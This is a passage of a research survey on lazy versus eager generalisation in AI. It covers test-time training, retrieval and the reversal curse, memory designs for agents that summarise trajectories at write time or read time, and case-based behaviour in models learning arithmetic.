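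Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment with 20 neighbours and confirmed the main pattern. Bits per byte fell to 51% of the original value on code and 68% on European Parliament proceedings. The method also helped a newer reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues did not test the claim that training beats putting the neighbours in the prompt. On their modest hardware, the smallest GPT-2 took about 13 seconds per Wikipedia text and more than 12 minutes per book, because long neighbours need many training steps.

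### Choosing neighbours that add something

The nearest examples may all contain the same information. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. Nearest-neighbour search returns one sentence with his age and another with his date of birth, but nothing about his children.

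Their method, SIFT, picks each new example to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the answer as much as possible. For a query x and chosen examples X, it computes

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_Xᵀ (K_X + λ′I)⁻¹ k_X,

where k measures the similarity of two embeddings, k_X lists the similarities between the query and each example, K_X holds those between the examples, and λ′ is a small constant. Suppose that the question is a unit vector halfway between an "age" direction and a "children" direction, and that λ′ is 0.01. The uncertainty starts at 1. One sentence about age reduces it to 0.505, and a second such sentence only to 0.502. Adding a sentence about children instead brings it down to 0.010. The two sentences about age and the one about children are equally close to the question, so a search by distance alone has no reason to prefer the better pair.

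With the smallest GPT-2 and 50 examples, ordinary nearest neighbours reduced bits per byte to 78.3% of the original value, and SIFT reduced it to 73.5%. Training 50 times on the single nearest neighbour raised it to 133.3%, so a store full of duplicates could leave the model worse than no retrieval. SIFT's remaining uncertainty might also be useful for safety, because it stays high when the store lacks the relevant information. Its correlation with the model's error was about 0.4, so it gives some indication of error but can't reliably flag it.

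Hübotter and colleagues also compared training with prompting on Phi-3, a stronger model with 3.8 billion parameters. Given the same selected examples, training did at least as well as prompting, and it was more than 25% better on mathematics and code. *Efficient Test-Time Finetuning of LLMs via Convex Reconstruction and Gradient Caching* (Khamis and Maalouf, 2026) describes a faster method. It looks for a few stored texts whose weighted average lies close to the query, and saves time by reusing calculations when it trains on the same text repeatedly. With 1.75 seconds per query, it reduced GPT-2's bits per byte to 74.5% of the original value, compared with about 78% for both SIFT and nearest neighbours. The advantage disappeared when each method had more than about 4.5 seconds per query.

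Nearly all of these results concern text prediction, and Geng's experiments give reason not to assume that such gains carry over to reasoning. There is some evidence that they can, since by 2024 the leading programs for ARC, a set of abstract puzzles designed to test reasoning, relied on test-time training.

### Why a trained model gains from training again

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) gives a modern version of the argument for lazy generalisation. A model that never changes after training has to prepare for every possible input, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. The paper points out that only one of these possibilities will occur, so the model might as well train after it does.

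In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on familiar data, using neighbours from the model's own training set. They argue that even large models have too few parameters to represent every concept separately, so concepts interfere with one another. A few training steps near the query trade accuracy elsewhere for accuracy where it is needed. On ImageNet, refitting the last layer of a classifier for each image raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4%. On a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.0%, but ten of these specialised layers averaged only 36.4% when applied to all the digits.

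The gain shrank as models grew, including for language models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. If the explanation is right, there is less reason to use this kind of lazy generalisation as eager training improves, at least for familiar queries. The method also poses a safety risk, because each query produces a slightly different model that nobody has tested on anything else.

Test-time training can delay some learning until the query arrives without retrieving stored cases. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) trained models on the text of the prompt itself. Scores on questions about long documents rose by 5.6 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 3.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

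### Knowledge that a model has but cannot use

A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to answer a question that the fact settles. The best-known example is the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it as a case where a model is trained on a fact in which A stands in some relation to B, then fails to produce A when asked for whatever stands in the inverse relation to B. Swapping the words isn't enough to make a fair test, because "Every spaniel is a dog" does not imply that every dog is a spaniel.

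Lampinen and colleagues treat the curse as one case of a wider failure of latent learning. Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant now but may be useful later. The term comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but ran straight to the right place when they later became hungry or thirsty.

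A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle", followed by the question "Who did Plato teach?", will later answer that question without the sentence in its prompt. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model will also answer "Who taught Aristotle?" It has therefore stored the fact and can reverse such facts. But Lampinen and colleagues predicted that it would usually fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" without the sentence in the prompt. They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch, using artificial data so that they knew exactly what each model had been trained on.

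The codebook test used 4,096 made-up codes, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents gave a code's full definition, some gave a message with its encoding, and some gave both. For certain codes, a few symbols appeared in the definition but never in an encoded message. The trained model could recite these definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its context. When it was given only the code's name, it encoded almost none of them correctly.

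In the reversal test, the model learned 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep". It also saw the reversed form ("fep are meeker than dax") of all but 200 of these facts, and one in eight training documents showed both directions together. Despite having so many examples of how each relation reverses, it scored close to zero on the 200 held-out reversals.

The maze test was closest to the original work with rats. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Training used 15 of the objects as goals. The other five were never goals in that maze, although the agent passed them many times. In one version, agents learned by trial and error on images of 3,072 mazes. In the other, they learned to copy the best routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. In both versions, agents were much worse at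 finding the five held-out objects.

The researchers then put relevant past documents or episodes in each model's context, during both training and testing. In most tests they mixed these with irrelevant ones. With this retrieval, the models solved most of the codebook and reversal tests. Agents in the mazes also improved significantly but remained far from perfect on the held-out objects.

Two control experiments showed that the benefit came from having the right original record available at query time. Training the ordinary model on much larger batches of data did not produce the missing answers, and neither did retrieving irrelevant documents.

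### The skill that retrieval depends on

These experiments used "oracle" retrieval, meaning that the researchers chose documents they knew to be relevant. In the text mazes, they supplied only routes from the same maze that included the target object and began near the agent's position. A real system would have to find such records among everything it had stored. The experiments therefore show what retrieval could achieve if the search worked, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided the search problem.

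A model given the right document still had to learn how to use it. The models had oracle retrieval throughout training, but when the researchers removed the training documents that showed both directions of a fact together, success on the held-out reversals fell to about 12%. Removing the comparable documents from the codebook test reduced success to about 6%. An agent trained on image mazes with only one goal per episode also failed to reach the held-out objects.

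Retrieval thus relied on a skill learned eagerly. The models learned to use information from retrieved documents by training on examples that showed how to use information within a single document. Large language models get plenty of this practice from ordinary text, which probably explains why RAG usually works without special training. However good the stored records are, retrieval may still fail when it requires a kind of inference that the model never learned to make in context.

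A fourth test gave weaker support to retrieval. It used facts about 1,100 entities arranged in categories, with 64 possible answers to each question. When the data contained strong associations, the ordinary model often answered correctly without retrieval. For example, if every other bird in the data has wings, a model can infer that eagles do too. With weaker associations, both models did worse and retrieval had a clearer but still modest advantage. The data contained few examples from which a model could learn to use its context.

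Lampinen and colleagues state that models can and do generalise from their weights, even out of distribution, and that their own work identifies one particular weakness. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, in which Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on separate documents stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's assistant, the models sometimes answered in German. A chain of associations might be enough to produce this result, and success rates in such studies are usually low, but the boundary between the two kinds of generalisation remains unclear.

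### Adding the missing questions to the training data

The alternative, training on the reversed sentences as well, is a form of data augmentation. It takes more computation during training but removes the need for search at query time.

Augmentation suits reversals because each fact has one obvious reverse. It is harder when there are many possible questions. An image maze has 49 rooms of nine squares each, so with 20 objects there are 8,820 combinations of starting square and goal, or about 27 million routes across 3,072 mazes. A model would probably need only a fraction of them, but a developer would still have to guess which ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect augmentation and retrieval to work best together, since augmentation can cover the predictable questions and retrieval can cover some of the rest.

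In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the reversal curse by changing the training data. Their change raised a billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50%. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts with their method. This is good evidence that the curse is not a fundamental limit of models that predict text from left to right. But they designed the data with reversals in mind, so we can infer little from the result about questions that nobody anticipated.

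In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined how such fixes work by studying methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. (Arslan Chaudhry is also an author of the latent learning paper.) These methods improved reversals only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Inside the models, the forward and reverse facts looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in either direction. If that is right, the training had supplied the second answer in advance, much as augmentation does.

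### Two kinds of memory

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, describes a similar division in the brain. The hippocampus quickly records particular experiences, while the neocortex slowly extracts general patterns from many of them. McClelland and colleagues originally argued for two systems because fast learning in a single system would disrupt older knowledge. New experiences can instead enter the hippocampus first, and replaying them later gradually trains the neocortex.

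Lampinen, McClelland and colleagues suggest that keeping a record of the original experience also helps because the record can later serve purposes that were unimportant at the time. The evidence from animals is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions impairs latent learning in only some experiments.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, used kNN-LMs to test another prediction of the theory, that memory for particular examples should help most where general knowledge is weak. The models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. On sentences with relative clauses ("the pump that the engineers repair"), GPT-2 XL was right 89% of the time when the words were common and 41% when they were rare. Retrieval raised these figures to 95% and 70%, narrowing the gap from 48 percentage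 points to 25.

The improvement depended on what the program treated as similar. Retrieving sentences with similar meanings usually gave no benefit and sometimes did harm. Sentences with the same grammatical structure helped much more, even when the program picked among them at random, so a sentence about a different subject could be the better precedent for this task.

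## When AI agents should summarise their experience

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. At each step, the model reads what it can observe, chooses an action such as clicking a link or running a command, and reads the result. A trajectory is the full record of one task. Developers can give an agent a memory so that it learns from its trajectories without the model being retrained, but they have to decide when the agent should draw lessons from them. Agent memory therefore allows an unusually direct comparison of lazy and eager generalisation, because developers can change only the timing and keep the model and its past experience the same.

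A write-time system summarises each trajectory when the task ends and stores the summary, usually as a short lesson, a list of steps or a reusable skill. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the summaries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. A read-time system stores the trajectory itself. When a new task arrives, it retrieves a few similar trajectories and uses a language model to extract guidance for that task.

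In the pump workshop, a write-time agent that had just repaired pump E might store the lesson "if a pump vibrates and runs hot, check the shaft alignment first". This would help with the sixth pump, but it doesn't record the torque or that the torque was for a 40 mm shaft. A read-time agent still has both details and can allow for the new pump's larger shaft.

### An agent that stores cases

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built explicitly around the case-based reasoning cycle. The agent answers research questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One language model, the planner, divides the question into subtasks, and a second model carries them out. At the end, the agent stores the task s, the plan a and the outcome r as a case, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

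For a new task, the probability that the planner writes plan a is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) p(a | s, c), summed over the cases c in the store M.

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p is the probability that the language model writes the plan after reading that case. The formula has the same form as RAG's, with cases in place of documents. In practice, the program puts several cases in the prompt at once.

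The simpler version of Memento retrieves the cases whose tasks have the closest embeddings. A second version trains a small network, Q(s, c), to predict whether case c will lead to success on task s. For each past retrieval, training reduces the loss

−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c)).

Q rises if the agent succeeded after reading the case and falls if it failed. A case that resembles many tasks but rarely helps with them therefore becomes less likely to appear in the prompt. The store is lazy, but the program learns part of the retrieval step in advance.

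On seven sets of factual questions, the agent's average score for overlap with the correct answer was 59.9 out of 100 without stored cases. It rose to 63.6 with one case and 64.5 with four, then fell to 63.9 with 32. In another test, the agent stored cases from four of these sets and answered questions from the other three. The cases improved its results by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The new questions differed in style and subject, but the agent could still answer them by searching the web, so the plans in the stored cases remained broadly suitable.

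The benefit of case memory looks more modest in a test over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.5% without case memory, and from 80.5% to 85.4% with the learned version. The cases added about one to two points in each round, and most of the improvement over time came from something else.

Memento is also only partly lazy. It stores the plan and outcome but not the searches and results in between, so its developers had already decided which details later tasks would need. They compared it with an agent that had no cases, which doesn't show whether lessons written when the cases were stored would have worked as well.

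### Extracting guidance once the task is known

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, compared the two timings directly. Their system, JITMEM, keeps whole trajectories and handles each new task in four steps:

1. It finds the stored tasks whose descriptions best match the new one, using a standard keyword search.
2. A language model reads the new task and the retrieved trajectories, and writes a short briefing.
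3. The acting agent attempts the task with the briefing in its prompt, but without the trajectories.
4. The program discards the briefing and stores the new trajectory if a language model judges that the agent succeeded.

The same trajectory can produce different briefings for different tasks. In one example, the agent had to put a hot potato in a fridge, and the briefing focused on heating the potato first. When the task was to put a newspaper on a sofa, the briefing was based on the same trajectory but focused on checking the destination.

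The main tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They compared JITMEM with three write-time methods, which were ReasoningBank, which stores reasoning strategies; MemP, which stores procedures; and SkillOS, which maintains a collection of skills. The table gives success rates with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, as both the acting agent and the summariser.

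| Memory system | Time of summary | Summariser trained for the job? | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| MemP | Write time | No | 49.7% | 12.0% |
| SkillOS, untrained | Write time | No | 53.1% | 13.6% |
| ReasoningBank | Write time | No | 55.7% | 11.4% |
| JITMEM, untrained | Read time | No | 60.5% | 11.7% |
| SkillOS | Write time | Yes | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| JITMEM | Read time | Yes | 77.4% | 32.8% |

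Untrained JITMEM beat the best write-time system on ALFWorld by 4.8 points, but this is only about twice the standard error over three runs, so it is weak evidence by itself. On WebShop, it did slightly worse than two of the write-time systems. But with Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, JITMEM succeeded on 61.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS. Small models may struggle to pick out what matters in a long shopping record, in which case delaying the summary helps only if the summariser is capable enough.

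Training helped JITMEM much more than it helped SkillOS, and the timing probably explains part of this. For each practice task, the summariser wrote eight briefings and the agent tried the task with each of them. Briefing i then received the score

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average r of the eight).

If two of the eight attempts succeeded, the average would be 0.25, so the two successful briefings would score 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training would then make text like the successful briefings more likely. A write-time summariser can't get this feedback until a later task retrieves its lesson, which may be many tasks away. SkillOS had to group related practice tasks together to get around this. Besides preserving information, delaying summarisation therefore provides almost immediate feedback on whether a summary was useful.

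The trained version of JITMEM is partly eager, because its summariser learned how the simulated world works before the test began. For example, its briefings included the instruction to go to the lamp before examining a bowl with it, which the untrained summariser missed. But the system still depended on its cases. When the researchers made retrieval return nothing, success fell by up to 14.8 points on ALFWorld and 15.2 on WebShop, to about the level of the untrained system or below.

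Other experiments removed one feature at a time. When the summariser could not see the new task, the untrained system lost up to 3.1 points on ALFWorld and 4.6 on WebShop, while the trained system lost up to 11.4 and 10.4. These losses probably understate the value of waiting for the new task before summarising, because the program still used that task to choose which trajectories to summarise.

Condensing the trajectories before storage lowered the untrained system's score by 1.7 to 2.9 points on ALFWorld and by 6.8 to 8.2 points on WebShop. Storing failed attempts as well, even with labels, lowered it by 1.5 to 3.4 points across the two benchmarks.

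Results were mixed on τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents that talk to a simulated user and follow company rules. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in both roles, JITMEM raised success on telecom tasks from 50.2% to 72.6%, while ReasoningBank reached 61.6%. On airline and retail tasks, no memory system improved on the agent without memory by more than the variation between runs. Telecom tasks involve long procedures, which may give an agent more to learn from earlier attempts.

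The main comparison supports read-time summaries over write-time ones, but it does not show how much either adds to plain retrieval, because it did not include an agent that received the raw trajectories in its prompt.

### How repeated rewriting damages a memory

Besides storing one lesson per task, many write-time systems have a language model merge lessons and reword old ones after each task or small batch of tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that these revisions can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

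The researchers' clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, which ask for the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then supplied correct solutions and had the model update its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds through the same puzzles, it solved only 10 (52.6%). When the model instead summarised the whole set in one pass, it still solved all 19, even after the researchers repeated the process 50 times. The experience was the same in both conditions, so the drop must have come from updating the memory after each puzzle.

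The size of the fall is less certain, because GPT-5.4 had already solved these puzzles, and a model that succeeds partly by luck will tend to do worse on a second attempt. A larger test used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten runs without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This 20-point fall is still large, and it is better evidence than the result for the original 19 puzzles.

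More capable models showed the same pattern when they could inspect, revise and delete their own memories. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40%, then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from a peak of 58% to 48%, still above its 40% without memory. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause of the decline.

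Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty lessons to three causes:

- **Wrong groupings.** The model merges experiences that don't belong together, as if the workshop combined its bearing and shaft repairs into one lesson about vibrating pumps. When a model could choose what to keep, it took 568 examples before its store covered all six types of puzzle. Models that had to summarise eight new examples at every step often combined different types.
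- **Missing conditions.** Rewriting can remove the circumstances in which a lesson applies. "If a pump vibrates and runs hot, check the shaft" becomes "if a pump vibrates, check the shaft", which is wrong for pumps A and B. In a series of 15 simulated science tasks, a single shared memory gathered overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate of memories built separately for each task.
- **Narrow experience.** If the recent tasks are all very similar, the model writes lessons about their surface details. Agents with such lessons still solved exact repeats of the old puzzles but failed on simple variations.

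A further experiment varied how GPT-5.4 updated its memory while it worked through the same batches of puzzles in the same order.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and can see the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
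| Keeps the raw trajectories | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. But among systems that only added lessons, hiding the old ones improved accuracy by 20 points, which suggests that early mistakes also spread because the model reads them before writing the next lesson. The best lesson-based method was still 6.6 points behind the raw trajectories, so the model lost some useful information when it first summarised them.

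Raw records also did well on more practical tasks. With every raw record in its prompt, GPT-5.4 mini solved 90% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 54% without memory and 58% to 85% with different kinds of lessons. Lessons sometimes did better. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, Qwen3.5-27B solved 76% of tasks with lessons based on correct solutions and 73% with all the raw records.

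Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and letting the agent decide when a summary is worth writing. Summaries are still useful because a store of raw trajectories grows without limit, and an agent can't fit all of it in a prompt. In their puzzle tests, agents with this choice kept mostly raw records and generally did better than agents that had to summarise at every step.

### When general lessons work better

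Household tasks in ALFWorld resemble one another, so an old trajectory often contains most of what a new task needs. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent on less similar tasks, using six benchmarks that ranged from short programming exercises to repairs of large software projects and machine learning research. For each benchmark, the agent could use memories only from the other five.

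The table compares four formats for storing the same experience. It gives the share of tasks that the agent, using GPT-5 mini, solved at least once in three attempts.

| Memory format | Contents | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.523 |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | 0.534 |
| Workflow | The commands that seemed reusable | 0.538 |
| Summary | What happened and why it worked or failed | 0.546 |
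| Insight | A general lesson without task details | 0.560 |

An advocate of eager generalisation would predict this order, although the differences are small. The scores are based on about 490 tasks, so the agent solved roughly 13 more with insights than with trajectories, and 18 more than without memory. The search method also varied. The program found trajectories by comparing task descriptions, but for the other formats it searched with a plan the agent had written first. Some of the difference in scores could therefore come from retrieval.

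A raw record can mislead an agent. In one case, a stored trajectory about predicting house prices included a command with an option that the installed software no longer accepted, followed by the resulting error. An agent working on a different task copied steps from the trajectory that didn't fit and ran into an error. The corresponding insight was to inspect the evaluation code and allow for changes in software libraries. An agent given this advice completed its task.

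Most of what transferred between domains was general working practice, such as checking the required output format and testing small changes before submitting them. GPT-5 classified the cases in which insights had turned a failure into a success, and attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to reusing an algorithm. General lessons also caused failures, as when some agents read a lesson about the value of testing and then trusted their own superficial tests too much.

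Kim and colleagues also tried a form of read-time adaptation, in which a model rewrote the retrieved insights to suit the new task. The average on three benchmarks was 0.608 with rewritten insights and 0.630 with the originals, a difference of about six tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent can't easily predict at the start of a long task what it will need to know later. The rewriting model also had only the insights to work with, so it couldn't recover details that the first summary had left out.

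Agents can benefit from keeping many specific lessons. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) had agents write one to three lessons after each AppWorld task, then merged near-duplicates to produce 191 guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of 168 new tasks without memory, 89.3% with all the guidelines, and only 82.7% with a digest of 12 well-written rules. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson, and a summariser would probably have discarded them as too unusual.

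A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, benefited more from a selection of its own guidelines than from the full set. It completed 39.9% of the tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 guidelines and 55.4% with about 29. The program always included the guidelines that several lessons supported, then added others whose source tasks resembled the new one. The guidelines were written in advance, but the program chose among them only once it had the task. Selection gained seven tasks over the full set, only slightly more than the five that Jayaram and colleagues treat as noise.

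### What built memories gain and lose

A memory system that works better than no memory might still work worse than a simple search of the original records. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published memory systems with plain RAG on the original conversations. Most of the tests concerned personal assistants, which have to answer questions about long conversation histories.

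On LongMemEval, where each history contains about 50 conversations, all 11 memory-building systems did worse than plain retrieval with two rounds of search, whichever of three language models they used. With GPT-5.6 Luna, plain retrieval answered 90% of questions correctly, while the 11 systems answered between 63% and 84%. A few of these systems did better than plain retrieval on two harder benchmarks. On PersonaMem, which tests whether an assistant can infer a user's preferences, MemOS was right 50.2% of the time with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 48.7% for plain retrieval.

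These averages conceal gains and losses on individual questions. He and colleagues define a memory's "benefit" as the share of questions that only the built memory gets right, and its "tax" as the share that only plain retrieval gets right. Its accuracy is then

accuracy of plain retrieval + benefit − tax.

With Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval, plain retrieval with one search scored 77.6%. SimpleMem scored 73.6%, which is 4.0 points lower, with a tax of 12.0 points, so its benefit must have been 8.0 points. On PersonaMem, MemoryOS scored only 1.4 points above plain retrieval because its benefit of 18.5 points was mostly offset by a tax of 17.1.

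The benefits often came from work the system had done in advance. One question asked for the average age of the user, their parents and their grandparents, whose ages appeared in different conversations. A memory called PlugMem had already brought the ages together, while plain retrieval found only some of them. The losses often came from missing details. One user had mentioned spending $60 on coffee mugs for colleagues, but a built memory recorded only a general budget of $10 to $20 per gift. When asked what each mug had cost, the assistant gave that range instead of the correct answer, $12.

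Summaries can also preserve information but make it harder to find, by splitting a fact between entries, surrounding it with unrelated material or replacing the words that a search would have matched. Annotators who compared a sample of original statements with the stored versions found that MemoryOS had fully preserved 98.4% of them, but it still lost 11.4 points on LongMemEval.

Restoring access to the original history reduced these losses. When SimpleMem could also search the raw conversations, its accuracy rose from 73.6% to 82.8% and its tax fell from 12.0 points to 5.2. The tests favour retrieval, though, since many of the questions ask for something that a person said explicitly. On several benchmarks, a crude search for two rare words from the question was enough to answer more than half the questions.

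He and colleagues then tested agents that take actions, using the small model Qwen3.5-4B. Plain retrieval pasted the two most similar past trajectories into the prompt. The table compares this method with four built memories, including ReasoningBank and MemP, using each benchmark's own score out of 100.

| Benchmark | No memory | Two raw trajectories | Range of four built memories |
|---|---|---|---|
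| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 47.0–76.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3–44.5 |
| Mind2Web (website navigation) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 43.6–49.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 11.5–20.3 |
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 10.7–22.6 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0–78.0 |

Raw trajectories helped on four benchmarks and hurt on the two that involve websites. On WebShop, the agent did best with no memory. G-Memory, which retrieves general insights together with condensed trajectories, scored highest on τ²-bench.

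### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they seem, because the experiments differed in how similar the old and new tasks were, what the agent received, and how often a model rewrote the memory.

| Experiment | Old and new tasks | What the agent received | Rewriting of lessons | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Li and colleagues | Same benchmark | Guidance adapted from raw trajectories, or stored lessons | Varied by system | Adapted guidance, in most settings |
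| Zhang and colleagues, puzzles | Same types of puzzle | Raw records or stored lessons | After every batch | Raw records |
| Kim and colleagues | Different benchmarks | Pasted trajectories or stored lessons | None | General insights |
| Jayaram and colleagues, DeepSeek | Same benchmark | Stored lessons | One merge | Many specific lessons |

When old and new tasks are close, the details of a past case are likely to apply, and a summary can only remove them. As the tasks become less alike, more of those details are wrong for the new one, and the useful part is often a general habit such as checking the output format. Kim's trajectories still helped slightly on average, but on one benchmark of command-line tasks they lowered success from 0.315 to 0.270. This weakens the case for retrieval as the safer choice in novel situations. JITMEM's search, like plain k-NN, returns the closest trajectories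 even if none of them is close.

A raw case is also more useful when something adapts it to the current task. An agent given a pasted trajectory has to work out which parts apply while doing the task. This may be why pasted records lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on WebShop, while JITMEM's adapted guidance raised Gemini's success rate there from 38.4% to 61.0%. The two models differ greatly in ability, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zhang's agents did well with pasted records on ALFWorld, but those records came from very similar tasks and needed little adaptation.

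Write-time lessons did very badly in the puzzle tests because they were repeatedly rewritten. They did fairly well at IBM, where the system merged near-duplicates once and kept unchanged any lesson that the merging step missed. Zhang's one-pass summaries also held up. The evidence is much stronger against continual rewriting than against writing a lesson early.

Read-time systems avoid that problem because they start again from the original record each time. But like any case-based system that stores its own adapted solutions, they can accumulate errors if the model that judges success accepts a poor solution.

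None of these experiments varied all three factors together. A better test would compare pasted records, adapted guidance and lessons written once, using the same past trajectories for both similar and dissimilar tasks. It would also need to use the same agent program throughout. Jayaram and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory scored 79.8% in their agent program and 72.0% in a rival's, a difference almost as large as the improvement from memory.

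### The cost in tokens and delay

Summarising at read time takes one model call per new task, and summarising at write time takes one per finished task, so the number of calls is similar. The read-time call usually processes more text because it covers several trajectories instead of one, but it can shorten the acting agent's prompt.

On ALFWorld with GPT-5.4, the acting agent read an average of 9,000 tokens per task without memory, 19,700 with ReasoningBank and 10,900 with untrained JITMEM. These figures exclude the summariser. If each trajectory contained 5,000 tokens and JITMEM retrieved three, its summariser would read about 15,000 tokens, for a total of 25,900. ReasoningBank would read 5,000 to summarise one trajectory, for a similar total of 24,700. Longer trajectories would favour ReasoningBank, which summarises at write time.

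Most of the tokens spent on stored lessons often come from repetition, because the program sends the lessons to the model again at every step. DeepSeek's 191 guidelines raised its token use from 148,000 per task to 263,000. A smaller set of 47 guidelines raised it only 27% above the original 148,000 and still improved success by 5.9 points. With its selection of about 29 guidelines, gpt-oss-120b used 116,000 tokens per task, compared with 110,000 without memory.

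Building a conversational memory can take far longer than using it. The table covers 40 histories and 934 questions from PersonaMem, and Qwen3.6-27B answered the questions. The times assume that the system handles one request at a time.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens to build and maintain | Time to build | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, one search | 46.8% | None | 4 minutes | 3,000 | 3.7 seconds |
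| Plain retrieval, two searches | 48.7% | None | 4 minutes | 8,200 | 6.7 seconds |
| MemOS | 50.2% | 45 million | 35 hours | 1,400 | 4.5 seconds |
| Memory-R2 | 48.4% | 93 million | 86 hours | 2,800 | 1.4 seconds |
| Mem-T | 42.1% | 197 million | 59 hours | 65,300 | 7.3 minutes |

MemOS uses about 1,560 fewer tokens per question than a single plain search. At that rate, it would take roughly 700 questions about each history to save as many tokens as were used to build the memory, and the test included about 23 per history. Memory-R2 saves time instead, doing most of its work before the user asks anything and then answering in less than half the time.

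Summarising at read time adds a model call, which could double the user's wait for a question that otherwise needs only one. On a longer task, the summary may save the agent enough steps to make up for the delay. Untrained JITMEM finished ALFWorld tasks in 13.2 steps on average, compared with 16.2 for ReasoningBank and 17.8 without memory.

He and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system predicts what a user is likely to ask, based on their past interests and habits, and prepares summaries in advance. This again requires the system to guess which details will matter. A wrong guess would do less harm if the system kept the original records, because it could return to them, though the answer would be slower.

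## Neural networks that store cases in their weights

A neural network with enough weights can retain individual training examples, though it does not store each one as a separate file, as an agent that keeps raw trajectories does. Its answer to a query may depend on a few of those examples, much as a case-based system's answer does. So a network that generalised before the query arrived may or may not have learned a rule.

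### Arithmetic with a hole in the training data

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for this dependence in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* by removing training examples. A model that has learned the rule for addition should be able to add 50 and 51 even if it has not seen 50 + 52 or 49 + 51, whereas a model that relies on similar cases should fail when they are missing. They used "case-based" only to describe this behaviour and did not suggest that the network searches a database.

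The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on five kinds of problem: ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99, addition in base 9, addition modulo 113 (where the count returns to zero after 112), the formula a + 2b + 3, and word problems about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits. After training on a random 70% of the problems, the model answered all the others correctly.

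For the main test, Hu and colleagues arranged the problems in a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, and removed a square of 441 of the roughly 10,000 problems from the training data. This left over 95% of the problems for training, far more than in the random split. The model still did well near the edges of the square, but its accuracy collapsed towards the middle, leaving what the researchers call "holes".

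The holes appeared wherever the square was placed. GPT-2 had no hole in a square with sides of 10, where every problem was close to a training example, but its accuracy fell as the square grew. GPT-2-medium, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 had holes too. Extending the range of numbers to 500 didn't help when the square grew in proportion.

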